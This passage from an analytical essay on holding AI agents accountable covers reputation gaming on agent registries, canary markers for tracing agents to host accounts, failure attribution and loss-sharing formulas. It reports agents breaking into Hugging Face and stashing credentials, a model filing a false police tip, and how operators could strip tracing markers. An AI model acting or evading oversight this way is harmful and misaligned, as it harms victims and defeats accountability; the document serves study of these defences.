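The number of agents is also a poor guide to how many people control them. Some of the best figures come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes an unprotected database that listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple program, and the site didn't check whether an agent was an AI or a person posting as one. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 agents, roughly 12% of those registered,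 had posted or commented.

Even 17,000 may overstate the number of people involved. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined 18,651 X accounts that owned Moltbook agents and found that 30.9% had no followers, which suggests that they were created just to own agents. Moltbook is a place for agents to talk, not a job market, so there's no reason to expect the same ratio on ERC-8004. But an investigator could still find that a registered owner there is only a disposable account.

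The owner on record may not have controlled the agent at the time, either. Moltbook's database exposed the access tokens of all its agents, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that anyone with a valid token could act as the agent. A real owner could then blame an intruder. Under ERC-8004, owners can also sell an agent's identity, and Singh warns that the agent's reputation passes to the buyer. The ledger records the sale, so an investigator could identify the wallet that owned C's agent on the day of the deletion, but would still need to find the person behind the wallet.

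### How coordinated reviewers distort ratings

Free identities allow two kinds of cheating in a reputation system. An operator with bad ratings can start again under a new name, which ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, calls whitewashing. An operator can also create many identities, called Sybil identities, and pose as independent customers to praise its own agents or attack a competitor's. New accounts also make it harder to screen for misuse, because a service can't easily tell that they belong to one person.

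ERC-8004's ban on rating one's own agent applies to wallets, so an owner can avoid the ban by using a new wallet. But the new wallet normally needs some of the network's currency to pay the fee for posting a rating, so Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing where that currency came from. For each reviewer, they found the wallet that first funded it, then the wallet that first funded that one, and so on back to the origin. They grouped reviewers with a common origin and linked groups across the three blockchains when the same address appeared on more than one.

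A common source of money doesn't prove a common owner, because two strangers might receive their first coins from the same exchange. The percentages of flagged reviewers are therefore evidence of widespread coordination, but not an exact count of fakes. The reviewers' behaviour makes an innocent explanation less likely in the largest groups. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with one funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets were never active again.

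When Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged ratings, many agents had none left. Among agents that still had ratings, the median score on Ethereum fell by 11 points, which suggests that flagged reviewers had been inflating scores. On BNB Smart Chain the median rose by 9.1 points, so the flagged ratings there had pulled scores down.

Faking a reputation is cheap. The registry's own summary function takes a plain average, and the contract accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker can move the average to any target *t* with a single rating of

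v = (n + 1)t − nm.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Limiting scores to a range of 0 to 100 would prevent this, but most agents have so few ratings that one false rating could still noticeably change their average. For the median agent, one extra score of 100 would lift the average to 90. Posting a score cost a median of $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base.

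The designers never presented the plain average as a trustworthy score. Ethereum warns that unfiltered ratings are open to Sybil attacks, and expects other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. Xiong and colleagues write that these services do not yet exist as a general layer. One project, Helixa, computes its own scores for agents on Base instead of using the average, but only its users benefit.

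Singh advises users to rely on ratings from known clients or ratings with a proof of payment. Requiring a proof of payment would have left almost no ratings, since only 0.6% of those on Base included one and even fewer did on the other two blockchains. It also wouldn't have removed the suspicious reviewers, since Xiong and colleagues had flagged 92.6% of the Base ratings with a payment proof, the same share as among those without any evidence. The reviewer supplies the proof and the registry doesn't check it. Even if the registry did, an operator could still pay its own agent from another wallet, though it would have to pay fees.

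### Activity that the ledger misses

OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* examined Ethereum's main network up to 9 June 2026 and classed about 95% of its registered agents as inactive. This doesn't by itself mean that agents aren't hiring each other. In the discussion, one reader objected that agents might be working together and judging each other elsewhere, with only some of this recorded on the ledger. OB-David agreed that this was a significant limitation and added that the main network might be unrepresentative, because its high fees push activity to cheaper networks such as Base.

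Xiong and colleagues' data largely resolve the objection about the main network. Base had 40 times as many ratings as Ethereum, but also the highest share of flagged reviewers. The objection about activity elsewhere is harder to dismiss, because agents work off the ledger and nobody can count their jobs from the registries alone. Agents with few ratings may have many satisfied customers. But an agent that knows them only through ERC-8004 can't see those customers, so the public ratings remain a poor basis for choosing among them.

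The payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace were small. Agents on Base with at least one traceable payment had received a median of $0.70 in total and a mean of $16.74. These totals exclude payments made through escrow or into shared wallets, which could not be matched to individual agents, so the true amounts are higher. Still, the figures give little sign of a market in which strangers' agents regularly do valuable work.

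### Deposits that a provider can lose

An operator could put up a deposit and forfeit it if its agent does bad work. Blockchain developers call the deposit a stake and the forfeiture slashing. ERC-8183 suggests stakes only as a safeguard for valuable jobs, and ERC-8004 leaves the rules for validators' stakes to others. Neither standard specifies how large a provider's deposit should be or what counts as bad work.

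The right size for the deposit depends on whether it is meant to deter cheating or pay for the damage. Suppose a dishonest provider would gain 100 euros by cheating and had a one-in-four chance of being caught and losing its deposit. Any deposit above 400 euros would make cheating unprofitable on average, but 400 euros would cover only a thirtieth of the woman's bill.

Full cover would be expensive for a small job. The deposit would have to stay locked for several weeks, because she took that long to notice the loss. If C could otherwise earn 5% a year on its money, locking up 12,000 euros for 30 days would cost it about 49 euros, more than twice its fee. C could use one deposit for a hundred jobs and reduce the cost to about 50 cents per job, but a faulty converter might damage many customers' files at once, and the deposit would pay for only one archive. Large deposits would also shut out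 small operators that can't spare the money.

Someone would also have to decide when an operator loses its deposit. C could blame B for dropping the condition, and an evaluator who saw only C's job could not settle this. A large deposit gives a dishonest client a reason to make false claims and to bribe the evaluator. Proper arbitration would reduce that risk, but it could easily cost more than a 20-euro job is worth. Even a correct decision would not help the woman unless the rules sent the money to her rather than to B, C's client.

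Deposits could also discourage fake reviews. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reviewers should put down a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes the review, or that ratings should count for more when the reviewer has made larger payments. They didn't build or test either system. Honest customers might not bother to lock up money to review a 70-cent purchase, and the remaining reviews could then come mostly from people with a financial interest in the result.

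### Verified owners

Xiong and colleagues also recommend limiting the influence of each person or organisation instead of each wallet. The registry could group wallets by their source of funds or by a verified identity and cap the weight of each group's ratings. It could also extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every wallet in the owner's group.

Grouping wallets by funding source doesn't require anyone to prove their identity. But once cheaters know the rule, they can fund each wallet from a different source, while unrelated customers of one exchange may have to share a single cap. Verified identities are harder to fake in large numbers, and under ERC-8183 a client can already attach a hook that requires an identity check before any money goes into escrow. But someone has to carry out these checks, and the standards were supposed to let agents trade without a gatekeeper.

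Stricter checks may also drive people away. In the same discussion, OB-David worried that requiring verifiable interactions would further reduce the number of genuine participants. Another reader answered that a small group, such as a consortium of businesses, could produce more reliable information because it had clear boundaries. This is plausible, but the consortium would make its part of the market safer by excluding strangers. With its own admission rules, it belongs to the second of the settings that Reid and colleagues distinguish, where companies accept common rules.

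Putting C's legal name on the ledger would also reduce its privacy, because competitors could connect the name to every job C had ever done from that wallet, and C could never remove the record. A verifier could instead disclose the name only in a dispute. It would have to repeat the check whenever someone sold the agent's identity, and it would need rules for deciding whose complaint justified disclosure. The woman might then learn the name of a company she could sue, although that company might not have 12,000 euros.

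## Tracing an observed agent to its operator

Verifying owners in advance requires a gatekeeper, which the open market often lacks. Another approach is to let agents act anonymously and trace them only when something goes wrong. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this when a hosting company runs the agent's model.

### What victims see and what hosts log

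Many operators use a model run by a host, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The host can log the text that the agent sends to the model, the model's output, the time, the session (one run of the agent) and the customer's account, but it doesn't see what the agent then does in the world. A victim sees only the agent's messages, phone calls or network traffic, none of which leads to the customer's account.

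In July 2026 an autonomous agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The company could reconstruct the attack from this log, but it didn't know which model had carried it out. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability.

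The two companies had matched their records the day before. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alarm on its own network led its staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in. The credentials happened to link the two companies' records because they appeared in both. But OpenAI was both host and operator here, so it didn't have to identify a customer.

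In a smaller case that took longer, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later, according to CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

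Chocron and colleagues concede that investigators can already solve individual cases with platform records, payment trails and court orders. They worry that each case needs its own investigation across several companies, while agents can cause incidents much faster than people can investigate them.

### From a marker to an account

The method uses a marker, called a canary, that an investigator places on purpose. It has five steps.

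1. A victim reports the agent to an authority that hosts have agreed to work with, such as the police, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company.
2. The authority puts a distinctive marker where the agent will read it. If the agent answers messages, this can be a made-up reference code in a message. Otherwise, the authority predicts where the agent will go next, plants the marker there and records when the agent reads it.
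3. The agent sends the text to its model to decide what to do next, so the marker enters the host's log.
4. The authority gives the host the marker and a narrow time window. If it doesn't know which host the agent uses, it has to ask several.
5. The host searches the sessions from that window and finds the one with the marker, and with it the account. It can warn the operator or suspend the account itself, or give the authority the account details if the law requires it.

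A code works well if the operator passes incoming text to the model unchanged. A malicious operator might have another program rewrite the text first, which can remove the code. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use markers in the meaning of the text, such as a caller's topic and manner of speaking or the type of a web page. The authority draws *k* of these at random from a longer list, and the host reports a match if it finds at least *m* of them.

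An operator who knows the whole list still doesn't know which markers the authority drew, or whether a given message comes from the authority or an ordinary victim. To be safe, the operator would have to alter everything on the list, including information the agent needs. For example, a scam agent that no longer receives information about its victim's mood and worries will struggle to keep the conversation going.

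### Detection rates in the experiments

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings. For chats and forums, a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B, wrote conversations for 21 harmless and 21 malicious scenarios. For web agents, they put markers into 10,000 real web pages and ran the pages through common text-extraction tools. In the third test, a working agent built on Qwen 3.5-9B tried to break into 15 practice websites.

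In unaltered chats, the search found nearly every code, with almost no false matches. After a second model rewrote the chats, only about 20% of the codes survived, even though its instructions were to keep reference codes. On web pages, ordinary clean-up tools often removed codes from hidden parts of the page, even when nobody was trying to evade the search. In the visible text, every type of code survived more than 60% of the time under the harshest tool.

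Markers based on meaning survived rewriting much better. The chat and web results below come from the May version of the paper, and the break-in results come from the revision.

| Setting | Markers needed | Found, text unaltered | Found, rewriter didn't know the list | Found, rewriter knew the list | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 7 of 20 | About 100% | Over 97% | Not tested | About 1% |
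| Web pages | 3 of 5 | About 100% | Not tested | 82% | Near zero |
| Break-in exercises | 5 of 7 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 3.8% |

The break-in figures are the least certain because they come from a few dozen marked sessions, and Chocron and colleagues say they chose the detector's sensitivity after seeing the results. The revision includes a harder chat test, with 180,000 marked conversations and a rewriter that knew the list. The host found 92% of the conversations when it required two of nine markers for a match but only 47% when it required four, so a stricter rule protects innocent customers but makes evasion easier.

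The evidence is mixed on whether evasion ruins the agent's performance. When a rewriter tried to strip codes from the practice websites, the agent's success rate fell from 51% to 9%, and most codes in file names still got through. With markers based on meaning, any loss in performance was hard to see. In one comparison with five markers, the agent solved 21% of the exercises without a rewriter and 25% with one that knew the list of markers, a difference that Chocron and colleagues attribute to the small sample. The rewriter in the break-in tests was a small model. A stronger one might damage the task less, so the drop to 9% may overstate how much evasion would hurt a well-equipped operator's agent.

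Searching the logs looks feasible. In tests on up to 13,000 sessions, the time needed to find a code grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Anthropic has searched far more of its own records for incidents in which its models had reached real systems. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. An earlier, narrower search had missed one incident. A host that receives an exact code and a time window has a much easier job, although it would be searching its customers' sessions instead of its own tests.

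### False matches and misuse of the search

Even a low rate of false matches can implicate many people at a large host. Suppose each marker occurs by chance in a share *p* of innocent sessions, independently of the others. The probability that an innocent session matches is then

P = Σ (k choose i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to k,

where "k choose i" is the number of ways to pick *i* of the *k* markers. In the break-in test, the detector reported an average of 6.3 of the 28 possible markers in an unmarked session, so *p* was about 0.225. With five of seven markers needed, the formula gives 0.8%. The measured rate was 3.8%, almost five times as high, probably because some markers tend to occur together. The formula alone is therefore a poor guide, and hosts would have to measure the rate on real traffic.

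If 1,000 sessions were active in the time window, a false-match rate of 3.8% would produce about 38 false matches as well as the right one. Chocron and colleagues want the host to rank the candidates and have its staff review them, with no automatic punishment. The authority could also repeat the test with newly drawn markers, since the right session should keep matching while many of the others drop out. A long random code largely avoids these false matches.

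A correct match can still point to the wrong person. If the marker is on a public web page, every agent that reads the page will carry it, including a search assistant that has harmed nobody. Someone may also have stolen the account's access key, or hijacked the agent with instructions hidden in a document. In both cases the account holder is another victim, so the account is only a starting point for an investigation.

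The same search could be used for surveillance, because a marker identifies whoever reads it, whether or not they did anything wrong. A government could put one on an opposition website and ask hosts whose agents had visited, and a company could try to unmask a journalist's research agent. Chocron and colleagues require hosts to authenticate each request, check that it has a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests each authority can make and keep a record for audits. They also assume that the host is honest and keeps the request secret from the operator, which stops scammers from fleeing but also means that innocent operators can't object.

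The host could suspend a harmful session on the basis of a match and its own review, but reveal the operator's name only under a court order. It could also tell customers afterwards that a search had matched their account. The host would still need to keep a searchable log of what customers send to the model, which is a privacy risk.

### Tracing compared with registration

Lawmakers could instead require every agent to register before it acts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests identifiers that would link subagents to the agent that created them, even when that agent had split a harmful task among them. A canary can't reveal that link by itself. But thieves could steal the identifiers, and attackers could use the identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

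Existing registers cover few agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the European Union's register covers only certain high-risk AI systems and probably leaves out most agents. The United States has no federal law on AI identity, according to *AI Identity* (2026), while Singapore's cybersecurity agency advises organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents.

China has built a national system meant to hold agents accountable without publishing who runs them. Members of the organisations behind it describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), written before the planned launch in the third quarter of 2026. A person proves their identity once and then links each agent to it. The Ministry of Public Security knows the person but not the agent, and the State Information Center knows the agent's pseudonymous link but not the person. A legal authority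 can identify an operator only by compelling both agencies.

| | Tracing with a marker | Public register | China's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Those whose model runs at a cooperating host | Those whose operators register | Those linked to a verified person or organisation |
| Who can learn the operator's identity | The host, and an authority with legal grounds | Anyone | A legal authority that compels both agencies |
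| Main cost | Log storage, plus work by the authority and host on each case | Registration by every operator, and upkeep of the register | One identity check per person and one step per agent |
| Who may make a request | Authorities that the host accepts | Anyone | A legal authority |

He and colleagues acknowledge that nothing technical stops a state that controls both agencies from improperly combining their records, but they argue that splitting the records at least leaves a trail in two places. Their system also has gaps, because services can accept agents that present no credential, and a registered person may be a front for someone else.

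A business that wants customers to find it loses little privacy by registering. But a public register would reveal far more than an occasional search about a private person whose agent books doctors' appointments, and most such agents will never harm anyone. Tracing also works on operators who would never have registered. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty targets, which suggests that even sophisticated attackers use hosted models.

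Tracing fails if the operator runs the model on its own machines. The agent still reads the marker and passes it to the model, but no outside host receives the text, and only the operator has a log. Anyone can download a model capable enough for this. Hugging Face ran one, GLM-5.2, on its own computers to analyse the break-in after commercial hosts' safeguards had blocked the work. At the time, Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the attacker was also using a downloaded model.

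A search that finds nothing is weak evidence, because the agent might run on private machines or at a host that doesn't cooperate, or the operator might have altered the marker. Registration can cover agents on private machines, but only if their operators comply or other services refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

### The account behind C's agent

The woman didn't notice that her family's originals were gone until weeks after C's agent had finished, which was too late to plant a marker. But Chocron and colleagues also allow the authority to use text that the agent has already read, if it is distinctive enough. An old family archive contains plenty of distinctive text, such as the file name "Oma_Lisbon_1962_reel3.avi".

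The storage provider could be the authority, since it is an infrastructure company and may have logged when each file disappeared. It could ask hosts to search for several of the lost file names around that time. All three agents may have read those names, so the host would need to look for the session in which the model also gave the delete command. A mark inside a photograph would be less useful, because the agent could convert the file without showing the picture to its model.

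If the host still had its logs, the search would lead to the account behind C's agent. That account might belong to C, or to another company that rents the agent to C. The search would not identify the woman, company A or company B. The session might contain B's request, which would help C by showing that nobody had told its agent to keep the originals.

In principle, an investigator could follow the chain back by repeating the search. If B's agent also used a hosted model, that model probably wrote the request to C's agent, so the same text should appear as output in B's session. The input to that session could contain A's request, including the condition that B's agent left out. Chocron and colleagues tested only individual sessions and leave combining several traces to future work. Each step would need another cooperating host, a surviving log, and permission both to identify the account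 and to read the messages.

If the companies had kept signed delegation records, the investigator could trace C to B and A more directly. Otherwise, the investigator would need B's and A's own records and might have to ask a court to order their disclosure.

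## Locating the fault and dividing responsibility

Suppose an investigator has found companies A, B and C and obtained whatever logs they kept. The investigator still has to find out where the work went wrong and how much of the 12,000 euros each company should answer for. Both answers depend on how much the logs contain.

### Measuring whether a log is complete

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how well a log shows who was behind each action. Every action has a chain of responsibility running from the agent that carried it out back to the principal. An investigator follows the chain through the log until the first gap. Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which the investigator reaches the principal. Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties the investigator identifies per action.

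Suppose we examine one file operation by each agent in the archive case, and the record of the handoff from B's agent to C's is missing.

| Action | Full chain | Part the log reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent lists the folders | A's agent, the woman | 2 of 2 |
| B's agent removes duplicates | B's agent, A's agent, the woman | 3 of 3 |
| C's agent deletes the old scans | C's agent, B's agent, A's agent, the woman | 1 of 4 |

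Completeness is 2/3, or 67%, and depth is (2 + 3 + 1)/3 = 2, compared with 3 for a perfect log. If the handoff from A's agent to B's were missing instead, completeness would fall to 33% and depth to about 1.7. Yet that log would be more useful to the woman, because she could trace the deletion to B's agent, which dropped her condition. A log can therefore score higher on both measures and still provide worse evidence about the disputed action.

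The result also depends on what counts as an action, which Nian and colleagues let each deployment define. If the log listed 5,000 file operations and 4,000 of them were C's deletions, losing the record of the second handoff would reduce completeness to 20%.

Even a complete chain may not explain the loss. A log could record that B's agent sent C's agent a message, omit the text, and still score 100%. Nian and colleagues use a separate measure, record fidelity, for how many of the necessary details survive. They also prove that if a rule depends on a detail that no entry contains, nobody can tell from the log whether an agent broke the rule. "Keep every original" would be such a rule if no entry identified the originals.

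The investigator must also be able to trust the log. B has a reason to alter its records before handing them over, and signing them after the dispute begins would only show that nobody changed them after they were signed.

If the logs are gone, the agents' text may still contain some evidence. Nian and colleagues describe a method in which each agent's word choices follow a faint statistical pattern set by a secret key. An auditor with the keys can estimate which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. In a harder test, with all agent names removed, it identified the agent only 22–24% of the time, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives. The method would help the woman only if B's operator had used it in advance and someone had kept B's message.

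Record-keeping is especially difficult for chains of agents. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares four types of automated system against six kinds of information that a decision record should contain. A program with fixed rules supplies five of them almost automatically, but a system of agents supplies none in full. The paper analyzes designs rather than real logs, so a careful operator could do better.

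### What counts as the decisive error

AI systems can read long logs much faster than people. Researchers test how well these systems find faults by giving them the log of a failed run and asking which agent made the decisive error and at which step. This line of work began in 2025 with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs that people had labelled.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the usual definition, under which an error is decisive if correcting that step and letting the run continue from there would have led to success. When several steps meet this definition, the benchmarks choose the earliest by convention.

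In the archive case, B's incomplete message and C's deletion both qualify. If A's decision to pass on the power to delete was an error, it also qualifies, and the convention would blame A's agent. Otherwise, it would blame B's agent.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead blame a later agent if it missed a mistake that it was responsible for catching and could still have caught. If A's agent had been required to approve every deletion and had approved this one, they would blame A's agent. The choice of rule might therefore change which company pays for the same mistake.

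People don't always agree on which agent or step caused a failure either. When Chen and colleagues' annotators worked independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assumes that analysts can reasonably blame different steps for the same failure, and tests models against several perspectives instead of a single answer.

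### How often AI systems find the fault

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models on Who&When, though not the most recent ones. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tested a method that examines handoffs. The method estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, then checks whether the receiving agent used that information faithfully, introduced a new error or passed on an old one. The final judgement takes these findings into account but can overrule them.

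| Test | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, with the model Opus 5 | Short runs from Who&When | 67% | 51% |
| Zheng and colleagues, with the model Opus 5 | Long runs from Who&When | 82% | 36% |
| Chen and colleagues, average over three systems | 220 runs with full logs | 66% | 30% |
| Guo and colleagues | Long runs from Who&When | 59% | 31% |
| Guo and colleagues | 811 runs with planted faults | 84% | 81% |

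Identifying the agent at fault is easier than identifying the step, because an agent usually acts many times in a run. Some of the samples are also small. Zheng and colleagues' scores on the long runs differ by multiples of 3.57 points, which suggests that they tested only 28 of them.

The planted faults come from *Who&When Pro* (2026), a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators made each one by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error, so they know for certain which step was at fault. But planted errors seem much easier to find than natural ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program on the wording of log entries. The program found the right step in 91% of runs with planted faults, but in only 27% of the natural failures that Chen and colleagues collected. Part of the gap may come from the training data, which included 6,257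 planted failures and only 218 natural ones.

Guo and colleagues' method needs no such training, and its scores show a similar gap on runs of the same agent system, although the natural runs were also longer. They also found that leftover fields in the logs revealed the planted step in 636 of those 811 runs, and they removed those fields before testing. The scores on natural failures are therefore a better guide to how well a method would work in a real dispute.

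Fault is harder to locate when messages are missing. When Chen and colleagues removed the instructions each agent had received, along with the description of the system, accuracy fell from 66% to 54% for identifying the agent at fault and from 30% to 17% for identifying the step. An investigator with only C's logs would have a similar problem, because the evidence of B's omission is in what A's agent sent to B's agent.

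When both messages are available, checking handoffs looks like the right approach for the archive case. Guo and colleagues' method should mark B's request as a new error and C's deletion as a faithful response to it. In their experiments, these checks found the right step 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points more often than tracing the flow of information alone. Handoffs can also reduce how much of a long log a model has to read. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and follows the handoffs backwards, so the model reads mainly the related steps. On two benchmarks, one with runs averaging 156 steps, this was slightly more accurate than the best rival method and used 66–90% less text.

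Accuracy may still improve, because a model can contain information about a fault that its answers don't reflect. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the internal activity of small models as they processed a log. For one model, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short runs, while the best way of questioning the model found it in 14%.

The agents involved could also judge the failure themselves. In Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues' *POIROT* (2026), each agent reviews the run alone and then votes privately on who was at fault. This beat a single AI judge in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 50 percentage points. But when the agents read each other's assessments before voting, they tended to agree on the same culprit, often the wrong one. These agents also had no employer to protect, whereas the agents of A, B and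 C might each have instructions to blame the other two.

Tools like these are accurate enough to suggest where a developer should look first, because the developer can check the suggestion and try another, but not to decide who pays. If Chen and colleagues' results carried over to the archive, a court that relied on such a tool would blame the wrong agent about a third of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that adding more AI judges doesn't necessarily help, and recommends a verdict of "unresolved" when the evidence fits several causes. It also warns that the fault may not lie with any agent. For example, a wrong permission setting can make a correct action look like a mistake.

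### Shares based on delegated authority

Even if everyone agrees on what happened, the companies may disagree about how to divide the loss. Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, offers a formula based on how much authority each party passed on. A delegation degree of 0 means that the next agent may only make recommendations, and a degree of 1 means that it acts without review. If α₁ is the degree for the first agent in the chain, α₂ for the second and so on, the weight of agent *j* is

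wⱼ = α₁ · α₂ · … · αⱼ · (1 − αⱼ₊₁),

and the last agent's weight is the product of all the degrees. Each agent's weight is thus the authority that reached it, minus the part it passed on.

Suppose the woman passed 0.9 of her authority to A's agent, which passed on 0.8 of what it received, and B's agent passed on 0.5.

| Party | Weight | Share of 12,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent | 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18 | 2,160 |
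| B's agent | 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.36 | 4,320 |
| C's agent | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36 | 4,320 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10,800 |

Sun states that the agents' weights always add up to 1, but this is a mistake. For three agents, the sum is

α₁(1 − α₂) + α₁α₂(1 − α₃) + α₁α₂α₃ = α₁,

which is 0.9 here. The missing tenth is the authority that the original delegator kept, 1 − α₁. Adding it repairs the arithmetic, but the original delegator in this case is the woman, so she would bear 1,200 euros of her own loss.

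A more serious problem is that the formula's weights don't depend on what the agents did. B's agent would have the same weight even if it had repeated the condition about originals. The formula also lets companies reduce their share of the loss by giving up control. Nobody reviewed anything in the archive case, so under a strict reading of Sun's definition, every degree is 1. The weights of A's and B's agents then fall to zero, and C bears the whole loss.

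Sun also proves an upper limit on any one agent's weight, but with three agents and a highest degree of 0.9, the limit is 0.999, which is hardly a restriction. The first version of the paper contains no experiments. Sun presents the weights as a guide for audits, and they could help an investigator decide where to look because they describe who held authority, but they are a poor basis for deciding how much each party should pay.

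### The "but for" test

A more familiar test is whether the loss would have happened but for a party's fault. In the archive case, B's omission and C's deletion both count as causes, because correcting either one would have saved all 12,000 euros. But the test doesn't divide the loss between them, since attributing the full amount to each would count it twice.

The test fails when either fault alone would have caused the loss. Suppose B's agent had also told the storage system to erase all files in old formats that night. B can then truthfully say that the originals would have been lost anyway because of C, and C can say the same about B. The test therefore clears both companies, even though they destroyed the archive between them.

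*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the test in terms of probability. It defines a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if that party's decisions had been removed or made harmless. This suits AI agents, which may act differently each time they run. But if either fault alone would certainly have caused the loss, both companies still have a contribution of zero.

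### The Shapley value

The Shapley value avoids this problem. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, but it can also divide a loss. It considers every combination of faults, including combinations that didn't occur. Let v(S) be the loss if only the parties in group S had been at fault. Now add the parties' faults one at a time, in every possible order, and note how much each fault increases the loss when it is added. A party's share is the average of these increases. For *n* parties, the share of party *i* is

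φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include *i*, and |S| is the number of parties in the group.

With only B and C, there are two possible orders. If it took both faults to cause the loss, the company that comes second adds the whole 12,000 euros. If either fault alone was enough, the company that comes first adds the whole amount. Each company comes first in one order and second in the other, so each bears half the loss in both cases.

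| Amount in euros | Both faults necessary | Either fault sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with B's fault only | 0 | 12,000 |
| Loss with C's fault only | 0 | 12,000 |
| Loss with both faults | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Loss avoided by correcting one fault | 12,000 | 0 |
| Shapley share of each company | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The shares can also be unequal. Suppose C's agent was so careless that it would have deleted the originals one time in four even if B's agent had passed on the condition. C's fault alone then has an expected cost of 3,000 euros, and B's alone still costs nothing. B's fault adds nothing when counted first and 9,000 euros when counted second, so B's share is the average, 4,500 euros. C's fault adds 3,000 euros when counted first and 12,000 euros when counted second, so C's share is 7,500 euros.

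The difficulty is finding out what would have happened in the combinations that never occurred. An investigator could put the condition back into B's request and run C's agent many times on a copy of the archive. Chen and colleagues used a similar method, rerunning failed systems to check suspected errors, and raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%. But they had working copies of every system. In the archive case, C would have to provide its agent with the same model and settings it had that day. The number of combinations also doubles with each additional party, so three companies have eight and ten have 1,024, and each combination may need many runs.

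Someone must also decide which acts were faults. If A was wrong to pass on the power to delete, and the loss would not have happened without all three faults, each company would bear 4,000 euros. B and C would each pay 2,000 euros less, although their own conduct would be the same. If the woman was also wrong to give A's agent full access, she would bear a quarter of the loss. The formula treats all four acts alike and cannot determine whether it was reasonable to trust A's agent with the files.

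### From causes to responsibility

Causing part of a harm isn't enough to make a party responsible, because people can cause harm without doing anything wrong. Hu and colleagues therefore add a condition, much like Thompson's, that a party is responsible only if a reasonably informed party in its position should have foreseen the harm.

C is responsible, despite B's omission, if a competent file-conversion company should know that customers often want to keep their originals. Otherwise, C's share is zero. Because the test allows nothing in between, a small change in the expected standard of care could shift thousands of euros in liability.

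Hu and colleagues assign whatever remains to an "institutional layer", meaning bodies that could have closed the gap through standards, certification, monitoring or compensation. When either fault alone would have caused the loss, B and C both have a causal contribution of zero, so the formula strangely assigns them nothing and leaves the entire loss to institutions. Replacing the causal measure with a Shapley share would avoid this.

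### The responsibility tensor

Responsibility can also mean different things. B may have handled the task worst, while A may have the strongest legal duty to the woman. Hu and colleagues record such differences in a responsibility tensor, a three-dimensional table with a number from 0 to 1 for each combination of party, harm and kind of responsibility. They list eight kinds: law, morality, standards, regulation, ethics, values, practice and professionalism. A party's overall share of a harm is the weighted average of its entries for that harm, with a weight for each kind of responsibility.

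The following example uses invented entries for one harm, the loss of the originals, and only two kinds of responsibility.

| Company | Law | Practice | Share if both count equally | Share if law counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 35% | 50% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 50% | 38% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 15% | 12% |

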